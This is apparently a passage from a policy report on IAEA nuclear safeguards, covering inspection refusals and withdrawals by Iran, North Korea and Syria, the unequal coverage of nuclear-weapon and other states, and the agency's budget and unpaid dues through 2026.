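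Iran signed the Additional Protocol in December 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the protocol provisionally until February 2006, did so again under the 2015 nuclear deal, and stopped in February 2021. Since then, inspectors have made no complementary access visits, which are visits to places not open to routine inspection. They have also lost access to the workshops that make centrifuge parts, so the IAEA cannot estimate how many centrifuges Iran now has.

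On 23 February 2021 Iran also stopped following modified Code 3.1, which requires a government to submit a plant's first design information as soon as it decides to build. The rule replaced the 180-day rule that had let Iraq build plants unannounced. Iran had accepted modified Code 3.1 in a side arrangement to its safeguards agreement, and the agency maintains that Iran cannot cancel it alone. Iran has since announced several new reactors without submitting the early design information.

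Iran did not breach its safeguards agreement when it stopped applying a protocol it had never ratified, but in the agency's view it did when it dropped Code 3.1. Inspectors lost information both times, and they could do no more about the breach than about the lawful decision.

### Named inspectors, visas and entry

Under INFCIRC/153, the agency proposes each inspector to the state in writing, and the state has 30 days to accept or refuse, without having to give a reason. The Additional Protocol makes refusal a little harder. If the state does not object within three months, the inspector counts as accepted. The state must then issue a multiple-entry visa, valid for at least a year, within a month of the request.

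Governments have a fair reason for wanting a veto over individual inspectors, since an inspector could be a spy. But a state can also use the veto to remove the people who know its programme best. In January 2007, a month after the Security Council first imposed sanctions, Iran barred 38 inspectors. In September 2023 it withdrew its acceptance of several more, who by Director General Rafael Grossi's account made up about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors for Iran. Grossi called this "disproportionate and unprecedented" but acknowledged that the safeguards agreement formally permitted it. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the Director General can refer them to the Board, which can ask the state to reconsider but cannot appoint an inspector over its objection.

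A state can turn away even an inspector it has already accepted. In October 2019 Iran refused one entry to its Natanz enrichment plant, saying she had set off an alarm for explosives. The IAEA rejected Iran's account and protested that Iran had also briefly prevented her from leaving the country.

### Special inspections

The agency may request a special inspection when the information a state provides and the routine visits are not enough for the agency to do its job. The state and the agency must then consult at once, and inspectors get access to further places "in agreement with the State". If the two sides cannot agree, they can go to arbitration, but that would give the state time to remove evidence. The model agreement therefore lets the Board declare a step "essential and urgent", and the state must then take it without waiting for the arbitrators to decide.

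In 1992 Romania's new government invited a special inspection to investigate secret plutonium work done under the communists. North Korea is the only unwilling state from which the agency has demanded one. In February 1993 the agency asked to see two suspected waste stores, because the waste could show how much plutonium North Korea had actually separated. North Korea refused, and the Board declared access "essential and urgent". According to a later IAEA account, North Korea announced on 12 March that it was leaving the NPT to defend its supreme interests. The Board found it in non-compliance on 1 April.

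States are obliged to accept special inspections, so North Korea's refusal was a breach. But the IAEA has not demanded another in the three decades since, even in Syria, where it had good grounds. It has probably held back partly because a second refusal would have shown again that it cannot compel access.

### Leaving the treaty

Article X of the NPT lets a party withdraw if "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests. The state must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and explain the events, but nobody has the power to reject its explanation. A comprehensive safeguards agreement lasts only while the state remains in the treaty. Leaving the IAEA, as North Korea did in 1994, does not end the agreement.

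In May 1993 the Security Council called on North Korea to reconsider withdrawing from the treaty. North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect, according to WISE, an anti-nuclear network. It then claimed a "unique status", neither fully inside the treaty nor outside it, and allowed only the inspections it chose. In a statement that the IAEA circulated, North Korea argued that the Secretariat had "accepted and tolerated" this status by inspecting on those terms. This was awkward for the agency, because refusing partial access would have meant seeing even less.

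In October 1994, North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its nuclear plants at Yongbyon, and inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze. When the deal collapsed in late 2002, North Korea expelled them. On 10 January 2003, it announced that its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice period in 1993. The treaty's members have never formally decided whether North Korea is still a member. Inspectors returned in 2007 under another deal, and North Korea expelled them again in April 2009.

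The agency has since watched North Korea from a distance, mainly by satellite. In April 2026 Grossi said activity at Yongbyon was rising quickly and put the country's arsenal at "a few dozen warheads", according to The News, a Pakistani newspaper.

Iran may also withdraw from the NPT. Members of its parliament were debating withdrawal in mid-November 2026, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). On 23 November the Russian news agency RIA Novosti quoted Azizi, a senior member of parliament, as saying that several bills were ready and awaiting the leadership's decision. Withdrawal would end Iran's safeguards agreement but not its duties under Security Council resolutions, which bind it as a UN member.

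### Syria's refusal and reopening

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria that it said was a nearly finished nuclear reactor. Syria denied that it was a reactor, cleared the ruins and put up a new building. It let inspectors visit in June 2008, then refused to let them return. The Board found Syria in non-compliance in June 2011 and reported it to the Security Council, which took no measures.

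The agency obtained little further evidence for over a decade. In 2024, shortly before rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad's government, Syria let a team take samples at three related locations. At one of them the team found many particles of processed natural uranium, according to the Arms Control Association (2025). The new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, agreed in June 2025 to give the agency unrestricted access.

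The new government then went beyond answering questions and, in a letter of 17 July 2026, told the agency about a store of nuclear material that inspectors had not known about, according to Davenport's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (2026). Inspectors verified about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal there (roughly seven significant quantities), much of it already in fuel rods. An excavation at Dair Alzour uncovered cooling equipment consistent with a reactor, according to AP's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026).

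On 9 September 2026 the Board declared that Syria was no longer in non-compliance. *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (Murphy, 2026) reports that no state objected. The uranium will stay in Syria under safeguards. Britain told the Board that it hoped Syria would now accept an Additional Protocol, but Syria can still choose whether to do so.

The agency's powers in Syria hardly changed between 2008 and 2026. The case was closed because rebels had replaced the government that was hiding the reactor. It helped that the Board kept the question open for fifteen years and that the agency was ready when a cooperative government took over. But nobody can plan on a change of government, and an active weapons programme could have finished a bomb in much less time.

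### Iran from June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, the day after the Board found Iran in non-compliance, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Grossi replied that a state could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

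On 9 September, in Cairo, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an arrangement on how inspections would resume at all declared plants, including the bombed ones. Later that month Britain, France and Germany brought back six Security Council resolutions that the 2015 deal had suspended. These again required Iran to stop enriching uranium and to let the agency check that it had, but Iran rejected their legitimacy.

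Inspectors did return that autumn. Grossi told the Board in November that they had visited almost all the undamaged facilities in Tehran, but none of the bombed sites. On 20 November the Board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to ask Iran for a full account of its uranium, according to JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status*. The same day, Iran declared the Cairo arrangement terminated.

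In early February 2026 the agency saw regular traffic in satellite images of the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. It asked to look inside, and Iran replied that the tunnels had been illegally attacked. Grossi attended indirect talks between Iran and the United States in Geneva on 17 and 26 February. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the agency stopped all its fieldwork in the country.

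Iran let inspectors into the Bushehr nuclear power plant in early June. On 10 June the Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, for a resolution stressing that Iran's agreement "cannot be unilaterally amended or suspended". That month Iran and the United States signed a memorandum on ending the war. Grossi believed the memorandum required Iran to admit his inspectors, but Iran said its key sites would stay closed until a final deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*. The two countries had not reached a final deal by November.

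| Period | What inspectors could visit in Iran |
|---|---|
| Second half of June 2025 | Nothing, and the agency withdrew its staff |
| Autumn 2025 | Almost all the undamaged facilities in Tehran, but no bombed sites |
| 28 February to end of May 2026 | Nothing |
| 1–3 June 2026 | Bushehr |
| Rest of June to early September 2026 | Nothing |
| 12–15 September 2026 | Bushehr |

Press accounts of this period can seem to conflict. AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) describes Bushehr as the only facility inspected "since last June". This is true since the second war began, but it leaves out the visits in autumn 2025.

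The agency has lost its count of Iran's enriched uranium and may not be able to restore it. Before the first attacks, it had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, and it estimated the rest from the plants' operating records. It believes more than 200 kg remains at one site, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. When inspectors lose continuity of knowledge, they usually measure the material again, but in Iran some of it may be under rubble or scattered by explosions. If inspectors return and find 300 kg, they may not be able to tell whether the bombs destroyed the rest or Iran moved it.

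The agency has also never seen Iran's fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Iran told the agency about the plant in June 2025, and inspectors were due there on the day Israel attacked. They still do not know exactly where it is or whether it holds nuclear material.

### Whether inspection is possible under attack

Iran publicly presents its refusal of inspections as temporary. It told the agency in February 2026 that attacks and threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". In November it said it was firmly committed to resuming them once conditions allowed, but that talks could not proceed while the American president was threatening its nuclear plants. According to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by the Iranian state outlet Press TV, Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that holding Iran responsible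 reversed cause and effect.

The United States and three European governments answered that safeguards obligations are not negotiable. In a statement to the Board, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (Farrey, 2026), they conceded that safety concerns had affected inspections but cited the agency's view that no technical or nuclear safety reason now kept inspectors out of the damaged plants.

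Iran's argument was sound while bombs were falling, since the agency had withdrawn its own staff. It is weaker for the long gaps between attacks. Inspectors went to Bushehr in June 2026, a few weeks after an attack damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor. The danger also cannot explain why Iran sent no written account of its uranium, or why it did not accept the agency's offer to examine the Isfahan plant's design at an office in Tehran.

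Iran has a better reason for keeping quiet: an honest report would show its enemies where to attack. It complained to the agency about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed the need for confidentiality. The agency must protect what a state tells it, but a leak could lead to the loss of the material and perhaps of lives. But a government hiding uranium for a bomb would make the same complaint, and inspectors in Vienna cannot tell which motive Iran has. The agency has suggested "technical and gradual measures", which seems the most realistic course. Iran could begin with the undamaged facilities, where inspectors would learn little that an attacker doesn't already know.

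### What follows a refusal

When the Board reports a state, the Security Council's response depends on the politics of its permanent members. The Council ordered Iran to cooperate after the Board reported it in 2006, and then passed a series of sanctions, but it did nothing after the Board reported Syria in 2011. The Council met on 27 October 2026 after the Board's long-delayed second report on Iran, but AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic because Russia and China can veto sanctions.

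The resolutions restored in September 2025 avoided this problem. When governments wrote the 2015 deal into UN law, they arranged for the old sanctions to return automatically after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Because a veto could only defeat that vote, it could not stop the sanctions from returning. But the restored resolutions did not get inspectors into any of the bombed sites. A binding order removes a state's legal right to refuse inspectors, but the state may still keep them out.

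The governments that used force acted on their own judgment. Israel, which is not a party to the NPT, bombed Dair Alzour almost four years before the Board found Syria in breach. Neither the Board nor the Security Council authorized the attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026. Bombing can destroy a plant if the attacker knows where it is, and the reactor at Dair Alzour never ran. But Syria's 73 tonnes of uranium stayed hidden for almost nineteen years after that attack, until a friendly government handed them over. In Iran, the bombing damaged the enrichment plants but also ended the agency's monthly checks on the uranium. Holding back has risks too, since nobody attacked North Korea and it now has nuclear weapons.

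Consent protects states from the agency. Inspectors cannot occupy a laboratory or arrest a scientist, and a government that finds their questions unreasonable can turn them away. If they asked to search a vaccine factory for reasons unrelated to nuclear material, the government could refuse without breaking its agreement. The need for legal consent therefore helps keep the agency's mandate narrow, but a state's physical ability to shut out inspectors who have a legal right to enter mostly weakens the agency.

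The agency's dependence on state consent leaves coercion to states with air forces, which are not bound by the agency's limits. Inspectors may look only for nuclear material, but according to AP, the attacks that began in February 2026 hit missile sites, airfields and command posts and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Denying the agency the use of force did not limit the use of force to nuclear sites. However, the war was about more than inspections, and an agency able to enter Isfahan might not have prevented it.

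## Which states are inspected and which are not

Israel and the United States, which both bombed Iran's enrichment plants, have nuclear weapons, and neither has to open its weapons plants to the IAEA. Israel has not joined the NPT, and the treaty exempts the United States and the other four nuclear-weapon states. Almost every other government has accepted safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material, although about half of these governments have little or no such material.

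### The figures

The IAEA words its annual conclusion differently for each class of state. For 2024 it reported on 190 states, excluding North Korea, where inspectors have had no access since 2009.

| Class of state | States in 2024 | Later figure | What the agency concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | 75 for 2025 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
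| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation unfinished | 61 | 63 for 2025 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement without an Additional Protocol | 31 | – | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement with an original small quantities protocol | 15 | 13 in June 2025 | No conclusion |
| Item-specific agreement | 3 | – | The items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities |
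| Voluntary offer agreement | 5 | – | Material in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or the state withdrew it as its agreement allows |
| NPT non-nuclear-weapon state with no agreement in force | 3 | 1 in June 2026 | No conclusion |

The first four rows together cover the 182 states with comprehensive agreements. The figures for 2025 come from the European Union, which also welcomed new agreements with Guinea and Somalia in 2026. That left Equatorial Guinea as the only NPT party without one in force, although the Board had already approved its agreement.

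The agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications "in 191 states" in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Inspectors can't have visited all 191, because in some of them the agency has no right to verify anything.

Some states go without the broader conclusion by choice. Brazil, which enriches uranium, has not accepted the Additional Protocol. Ukraine missed the conclusion again for 2025 because conditions outside its control kept inspectors from some of its declared material.

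The IAEA inspects some states more than others, even when their obligations are identical. Its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains how the agency maps the routes by which each state could obtain material for a bomb. The agency sorts these routes by how long they would take, from under two years to over five, and inspects the shorter ones more. By mid-2025 it had applied the latest version of this method to 45 states for which it had drawn the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. The expected number of visits stayed the same or fell in almost all of them.

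### Small quantities protocols

In 1974 the agency introduced the small quantities protocol, a simplified arrangement for states with hardly any nuclear material. The original version excuses a state from sending even an initial report on its material and suspends the agency's right to verify anything there. A state qualifies if it has no nuclear material in a reactor or other plant and keeps its total below certain limits, such as 10 tonnes of natural uranium.

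Ten tonnes is one significant quantity, so a state could hold almost that much without reporting it. The agency also has to rely on the state's claim to be below the limit, because the protocol suspends the report and the inspections that would test that claim.

The Board decided in 2005 that this was a weakness in the system. It approved a revised text that restores the initial report and the agency's right to inspect. States that have a nuclear plant or have decided to build one cannot use this text. The agency could not impose the change because each state had to agree to it, and twenty years later 13 had not. The agency has stopped drawing conclusions about those states.

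Saudi Arabia shows why the original protocol mattered. It kept that protocol until 2024, while building its first research reactor. Its crown prince had said in 2018 that the kingdom would get a bomb if Iran did.

By mid-2025, 86 states had the revised protocol and 99 had one version or the other. Safeguards are therefore largely paperwork in more than half of the states with comprehensive agreements. This is sensible where there is nothing to count, but it means the agency's near-universal membership is a poor guide to where its inspectors work.

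### Listed items and voluntary offers

The item-specific agreements in India, Israel and Pakistan follow the agency's oldest method. Carlson and colleagues date its first use to 1959, when the agency drew up procedures for a Japanese research reactor that ran on Canadian uranium. Under the general rules of 1961, safeguards "attached" to whatever the agency had supplied or helped to supply. The buyer promised not to use those items for any military purpose, and inspectors checked that it kept the promise. Safeguards did not apply to a reactor the buyer built without the agency's help, even one next door.

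All three countries are in roughly this position today. Safeguards cover Israel's small American-supplied research reactor at Soreq but not its reactor at Dimona, the presumed source of its plutonium. In Pakistan, they cover the imported power reactors but not the plutonium production reactors at Khushab.

The five nuclear-weapon states have even more choice over what is inspected. Each offers a list of civilian facilities, and the agency chooses which to inspect, usually only a few because it has better uses for its inspectors. The state can later withdraw material or a whole facility from inspection. The United States had submitted four reactors to inspection by 1962, before the NPT existed. The later offers were partly meant to reassure countries such as West Germany and Japan, which feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage.

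### The universality dispute of 1996–97

The first drafts of the Additional Protocol applied only to states with comprehensive agreements. Rosenthal and colleagues describe how members of Committee 24, the Board committee that negotiated the text, argued over this limit from July 1996 to April 1997. Egypt wanted the new measures to apply in a "universal and non-discriminatory manner". Spain, making a more limited case, conceded that only a state with a comprehensive agreement could have clandestine material, but argued that detecting it would take active help from other countries.

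In October 1996 the five nuclear-weapon states sided with India, asking for a title that mentioned only comprehensive agreements. Russia also objected to the cost of monitoring so many plants in the five countries. But Germany, Japan and other industrial states were unlikely to accept the protocol if the five accepted nothing. By January 1997 most of the five had decided to accept some of the measures. The committee's chairman proposed that they announce these to the Board before it voted, so that both groups would move with "a certain degree of parallelism".

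In return, the five kept control over what they accepted. Britain presented a text for all five, under which each would adopt the measures it had itself identified as useful for non-proliferation. The measures also had to be consistent with each state's duty under Article I of the NPT not to help other states get nuclear weapons. The United States warned that any attempt to improve on this text would fail.

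Australia proposed two additions. Each nuclear-weapon state would choose its measures "in consultation with the Agency", which would let the agency say what it would find most useful. The measures would also have to serve efficiency, which covered savings such as simpler visas for inspectors. China and Russia asked the chairman to delete the phrase on consultation. Britain and the United States said they could accept the deletion, and France, which had at first wanted to keep the phrase, later said the same. The chairman called the phrase useful but not essential and dropped it in April 1997, keeping the one on efficiency. Japan was disappointed and pointed out that the agency could start such consultations itself. It can, but a nuclear-weapon state has no duty to take part.

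The five made their offers to the Board on 15 May 1997:

- **The United States** would accept the whole protocol, except where it touched information or places of direct national security significance.
- **Britain and France** would apply measures to activities that involved non-nuclear-weapon states, and would allow complementary access.
- **China and Russia** made similar offers without complementary access.

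India, Pakistan and Cuba, none of which had a comprehensive agreement then, did not want the text to mention states like them. About three-quarters of their statements in the committee were objections on this point. India wanted to remove a sentence about protocols with other states "that are prepared to accept" some of the measures. But when Egypt, Syria and Jordan tried to cut the words "that are prepared", India defended the wording because it kept acceptance voluntary. The sentence stayed in the text with those words included.

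Cuba later joined the NPT and accepted the full protocol. Pakistan still has none, while India has accepted a very thin one.

### India's civil and military lists

India first tested a nuclear device in 1974, and for decades afterwards most suppliers refused to sell it reactors or uranium. In 2005 the United States offered to reopen this trade if India separated its civilian plants from its military ones and put the civilian ones under safeguards.

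India decided for itself which of its nuclear plants were civilian. Its 2006 separation plan classed as civilian 14 of the 22 power reactors it had built or was building. Six of the 14 were already under safeguards or due to be, as a condition of foreign supply, so the plan brought eight more under safeguards. The remaining eight of the 22 stayed outside safeguards, as did India's fast breeder reactors, which can produce plutonium well suited to weapons.

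In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, lifted its ban on nuclear trade with India. India's safeguards agreement came into force in May 2009. A plant comes under safeguards when India notifies the agency and adds the plant to the agreement's annex. India's additional protocol came into force in July 2014. It mainly requires India to report certain nuclear exports and makes it easier for inspectors to get visas and communicate with the agency's headquarters in Vienna. It does not give inspectors complementary access or require India to declare its uranium mines or nuclear research.

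The best objection to the deal is that if India runs its civilian reactors on imported fuel, it can keep its own uranium for the military plants, where inspectors never see it. Every inspection at a listed reactor will still find the fuel in order. Supporters reply that inspectors now visit more Indian reactors than before. Both points are correct, but the added inspections are a small gain because they cannot show whether India is making more bombs. India had about 190 warheads in early 2026, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates reported in Europe Sun's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan* (2026).

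### Fuel for submarines

Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153 sets the terms on which a state with a comprehensive agreement may take material out of safeguards to fuel submarines. The state has to inform the agency, promise that the material will not go into a weapon, and confirm that this use breaks no other commitment to use the material peacefully. The state and the agency then agree on when safeguards stop and resume, and the state keeps the agency informed of the amount and composition of the unsafeguarded material. The agency has no say over the military activity and no right to classified information about it.

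No state has yet used the paragraph. Australia may be the first, since it plans to replace six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones under AUKUS, its partnership with Britain and the United States. The IAEA (2024) reports that Australia gave it preliminary design information for the new facilities in March 2023. The reactors are to arrive as complete, welded power units.

Talks on the Australian arrangement, including where to draw the material balance area, were still under way on 11 June 2026, according to a statement by the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, *Agenda item 11* (2026). In the meantime, inspectors had made complementary access visits and taken samples at places connected with the programme. Once the text is final, the Director General will send it to the Board for "appropriate action", a phrase that doesn't specify whether the Board must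 approve it.

Brazil is negotiating under Article 13 of its agreement with Argentina, the two countries' shared inspectorate and the IAEA. According to InDepthNews, South Korea may follow, since Donald Trump announced in October 2025 that the country would build nuclear submarines in Philadelphia.

China has repeatedly put the Australian programme on the Board's agenda, over the objections of the three partners. The UK government's *UK right of reply on behalf of AUKUS partners* (2025) answers that the NPT's drafters foresaw naval propulsion. This is legally correct, but a practical difficulty remains. American and British submarines run on weapon-grade uranium, their reactors are designed to go decades without refuelling, and the agency may be unable to measure the fuel for much of that time.

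Australia has no enrichment or reprocessing plant, so a sealed reactor there is still a fairly poor source of bomb material. Australia would have to cut out the fuel and then build a plant to process it. Brazil is a harder case because it enriches its own uranium, and material could leave safeguards before anyone had sealed it into a reactor. Brazil also has no Additional Protocol, so inspectors have fewer ways to look for a diversion elsewhere.

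The older item-specific agreements are stricter on this point because they rule out any military purpose. India therefore may not put safeguarded fuel in a submarine, while Australia may arrange to do so.

### Discrimination or different promises

Governments have called this system discriminatory since the NPT negotiations. The usual defence is that inspectors check whether states keep their promises, and states have made different promises. Japan promised not to acquire a bomb, so plutonium missing from a Japanese store is evidence of a possible breach. The United States made no such promise. Plutonium missing from an American store outside safeguards might have gone into a warhead, which the NPT does not forbid.

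This is a good defence of the difference in routine inspections. Checking every American power reactor would cost a great deal and could not establish that the United States was keeping its main promise, not to help others get the bomb. But it doesn't justify the outcome in Committee 24. As Spain argued, information from the five nuclear-weapon states would help inspectors check what other countries were doing, and the agency knows best what information it needs for that. Asking the five to consult it would have burdened them very little.

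The defence also does not cover India, which obtained much of the nuclear trade that other states had given up the bomb to get. No inspectorate checks the promises the five did make, including the one in Article VI to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

As a result, the agency inspects least in the states that have nuclear weapons. Nine countries had an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026, none of them under safeguards. Governments also declared about 379 tonnes of civilian plutonium at the end of 2024, only about 146 tonnes of it under IAEA or Euratom safeguards, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026). The other 232 tonnes must be almost entirely in nuclear-armed states, because comprehensive agreements cover civilian plutonium everywhere else. That is 29,000 significant quantities of 8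 kg each, more than twice the number of warheads in the world. The owners have committed not to use this plutonium for military purposes, but international inspectors do not verify that they comply.

These exemptions affect which governments have a reason to restrain the agency. They don't narrow its subject, since inspectors would count plutonium in Russia just as they do in Japan. In Committee 24, much of the pressure to limit the protocol's complementary access visits came from non-nuclear-weapon states, which would have to admit the inspectors. Japan wanted complementary access only to resolve specific questions, and Germany wanted it to be selective. The five nuclear-weapon states can vote for stronger inspections knowing that they can decline them at home. The NPT would probably not exist without their exemption, but the exemption leaves it mostly to other governments to restrain the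 inspectors.

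## Who pays for inspections and how budgets limit them

The United States and China open few of their nuclear plants to the IAEA, but together they pay 45% of its annual budget. The United States alone pays about a quarter of the budget. In *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, Carlson and Tilemann (2026) criticize both countries for increasingly paying late. These delays can leave the agency without the money to pay its inspectors.

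### Dues, donations and who approves them

Every member must pay dues, called assessed contributions, which fund the IAEA's regular budget. The General Conference sets each member's share every year, most recently in the *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget*. The dues for 2026 total €439 million.

The Director General drafts the budget and the Board sends it to the General Conference, which can approve it or return it but cannot rewrite it. The agency plans its work two years at a time, but its members approve funding for only one year at a time. An amendment to the Statute would allow two-year budgets. By July 2023, 61 of the 178 members had accepted it, about half the number needed, according to the IAEA's *The Agency's Budget Update for 2025* (2024).

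Budgets need a two-thirds majority to pass, but governments usually seek consensus, which gives the most influence to those that want to spend least. In May 2026 the EU (2026) told the Board's budget committee that the draft budget for 2027 meant "real cuts" that could not go on indefinitely, but supported it "in the spirit of consensus".

*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) sets the operational budget for 2026 at €436.1 million, excluding €6 million for buildings and equipment. Nuclear verification gets €171.4 million of this, or 39%. Safety and security together get €42.8 million, about 10%. Administration gets €94.6 million, and the remaining €127.3 million goes to promoting civilian uses of nuclear technology, such as power, medicine and farming.

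Governments can also give extra money voluntarily, usually for work they particularly want. The Group of 77 (2026), the developing countries' bloc at the UN, noted that voluntary contributions made up 34.7% of the agency's €708.2 million revenue in 2025, which is about €246 million. The budget lists work that the agency plans to do but can't pay for from dues, and the Secretariat then looks for donors. Dependence on donors varies a great deal from one kind of work to another:

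| Work planned for 2026 | Paid from dues | Voluntary money sought | Voluntary share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementing safeguards | €150.1 million | €33.5 million | 18% |
| Safety of nuclear installations | €12.2 million | €8.0 million | 40% |
| Other verification activities | €3.2 million | €5.0 million | 61% |
| Nuclear security | €7.3 million | €43.0 million | 85% |

These figures leave out capital spending and technical cooperation projects. The agency is legally bound to carry out safeguards, and its members jointly pay for most of that work. Its nuclear security work depends almost entirely on donors.

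### Zero real growth and zero nominal growth

Since the 1980s, large contributors have tried to stop the budgets of UN bodies from growing. According to Carlson and Tilemann, the policy came from the Geneva Group, an informal alliance of the main Western contributors. It began as zero real growth, under which a budget rises only with prices. It later became zero nominal growth, under which the budget stays fixed and inflation reduces what it can buy.

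The 2025 budget followed the milder rule and rose by 2.2% to match prices. Even that involved cuts, because the agency had to absorb €4.8 million a year in higher energy costs. For 2026 and 2027 the Secretariat again proposed zero real growth, which under the agency's formula meant a rise of 3.8% each year. Members chose zero nominal growth instead. The loss compounds, because the second year's budget misses both rises:

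2026: €442.1 million × 0.038 ≈ €16.8 million

2027: €442.1 million × (1.038² − 1) ≈ €34.2 million

The total is €51 million over two years. The Secretariat found savings of €4.4 million for the same period, less than a tenth of the total.

For verification, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Year | Growth rule | Verification budget | Value in 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Zero real growth | €171.4 million | €171.4 million |
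| 2026 | Zero nominal growth | €171.4 million | €165.1 million |
| 2027 (planned) | Zero nominal growth | €171.4 million | €159.1 million |

By 2027, the verification budget will have lost about 7% of its purchasing power. The true loss may be somewhat smaller, because only about 2 points of the 3.8% are forecast inflation. The other 1.8 points are a correction factor, presumably for earlier years when prices rose faster than forecast.

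Over a longer period, however, safeguards funding appears to have grown faster than the number of places it must cover. In 1986 the agency spent $38 million on safeguards at some 900 facilities and other locations, which is roughly $115 million today by American consumer prices. The 2026 verification budget is worth about $190–200 million and has to cover over 1,300 places. Exchange rates make the comparison rough, but it suggests that real spending has risen by about 70% in forty years and the number of places by about 45%, leaving a little under a fifth more money for each place.

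Zero real growth did not hold in every year. In 2003, for instance, governments agreed to a real increase, mostly for safeguards, phased in over several years. But the inspectors' task also grew. Since 1986 the agency has started searching whole countries for undeclared plants and paying for satellite images and a network of laboratories to analyse swabs. The IAEA says the amount of nuclear material under safeguards is now at a record level. New plants also add costs. The 2025 budget set aside €1.4 million just to work out how to inspect a Japanese plant that will make plutonium fuel.

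### Unpaid dues

The IAEA relies on members paying their dues to fund its budget. In September 2023 they owed more than €200 million, and 44% of them were in arrears, including the largest donors. Director General Grossi told the Board that in a month he would be unable to pay "salaries or for the lights", according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns*. He said the only similar crisis had been in 1995. Enough money arrived to keep the agency open, and its finances recovered during 2024.

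The problem returned in late 2025. That November the EU (2025) noted that Grossi had reported a serious cash shortage, and said all its member states had paid in full. The 2025 accounts showed €124.2 million in unpaid contributions, or 28% of a year's dues, and the EU (2026) called the increase unprecedented. The total was higher in September 2023, but some of that money was probably just late and arrived before the end of the year. The agency spent 99.8% of its 2025 regular budget, so it had saved almost nothing to make up for the missing dues.

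In June 2026 Grossi warned the Board that the agency had only enough money to operate until mid-August. More than half the members had not yet paid for the year, according to the EU's *Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026), and those members again included some of the largest contributors. The agency did not shut down in August, and its inspectors were at Iran's Bushehr reactor in mid-September. But Carlson and Tilemann described the crisis as ongoing that month.

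The Secretariat has proposed enlarging the Working Capital Fund, a reserve that covers bills while dues are late, to one-twelfth of the regular budget. That is about €37 million, enough for roughly a month's work. Governments are to discuss the details in 2027. A reserve of that size would help when a large member pays a few weeks late, but it would be far too small if the United States skipped a year's dues.

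The penalty for not paying is also mild, since a member loses its vote only when it is more than two years in arrears. A country that owes a quarter of the dues could therefore fall about €220 million behind, half the agency's annual budget, and still vote. Carlson and Tilemann think the rule has been enough to prevent very long defaults. But it doesn't penalize delays of several months, which have twice brought the agency close to running out of cash.

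### Whether scarcity keeps the agency narrow

A tight budget plausibly keeps the IAEA from working outside its mandate. Salaries and staff benefits take up 74% of the operational budget, and inspectors are already stretched. A Director General who wanted to investigate missiles or chemical plants would therefore have to take people away from accounting for plutonium. Governments would notice, and those that wanted the plutonium accounted for would object.

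The record gives this argument little support. At the September 2023 Board meeting where he warned about salaries, Grossi also presented Atoms4Food, a new programme to help countries grow more food using nuclear techniques. He launched it with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization the following month. The agency also has programmes on plastic pollution, cancer care and diseases that spread from animals to people. During the same years of tight budgets, its safety teams in Ukraine took on work involving power lines and local ceasefires.

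All this work has some connection to nuclear technology or nuclear safety, and the agency's Statute gives it a broad task of promoting peaceful uses, so it is hard to call the food programme a breach of the mandate. But the agency kept starting new work when it ran short of money. The shortage may even have encouraged this, because an agency funded by fixed dues has to look for donors, and it is easier to persuade them to fund a programme on cancer or hunger than another year of routine inspections. The budget for 2026–27 includes a plan to find "non-traditional donors".

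Voluntary contributions have also paid for new verification work. In 2015 the agency estimated that monitoring the Iran nuclear deal and applying the Additional Protocol there would cost about €9.2 million a year. The regular budget had no money for this, so governments at first covered it with voluntary contributions. The Iraq inspections of the 1990s had also relied on borrowed experts and money from outside the regular budget. In both cases, powerful governments wanted the work done and found the money for it.

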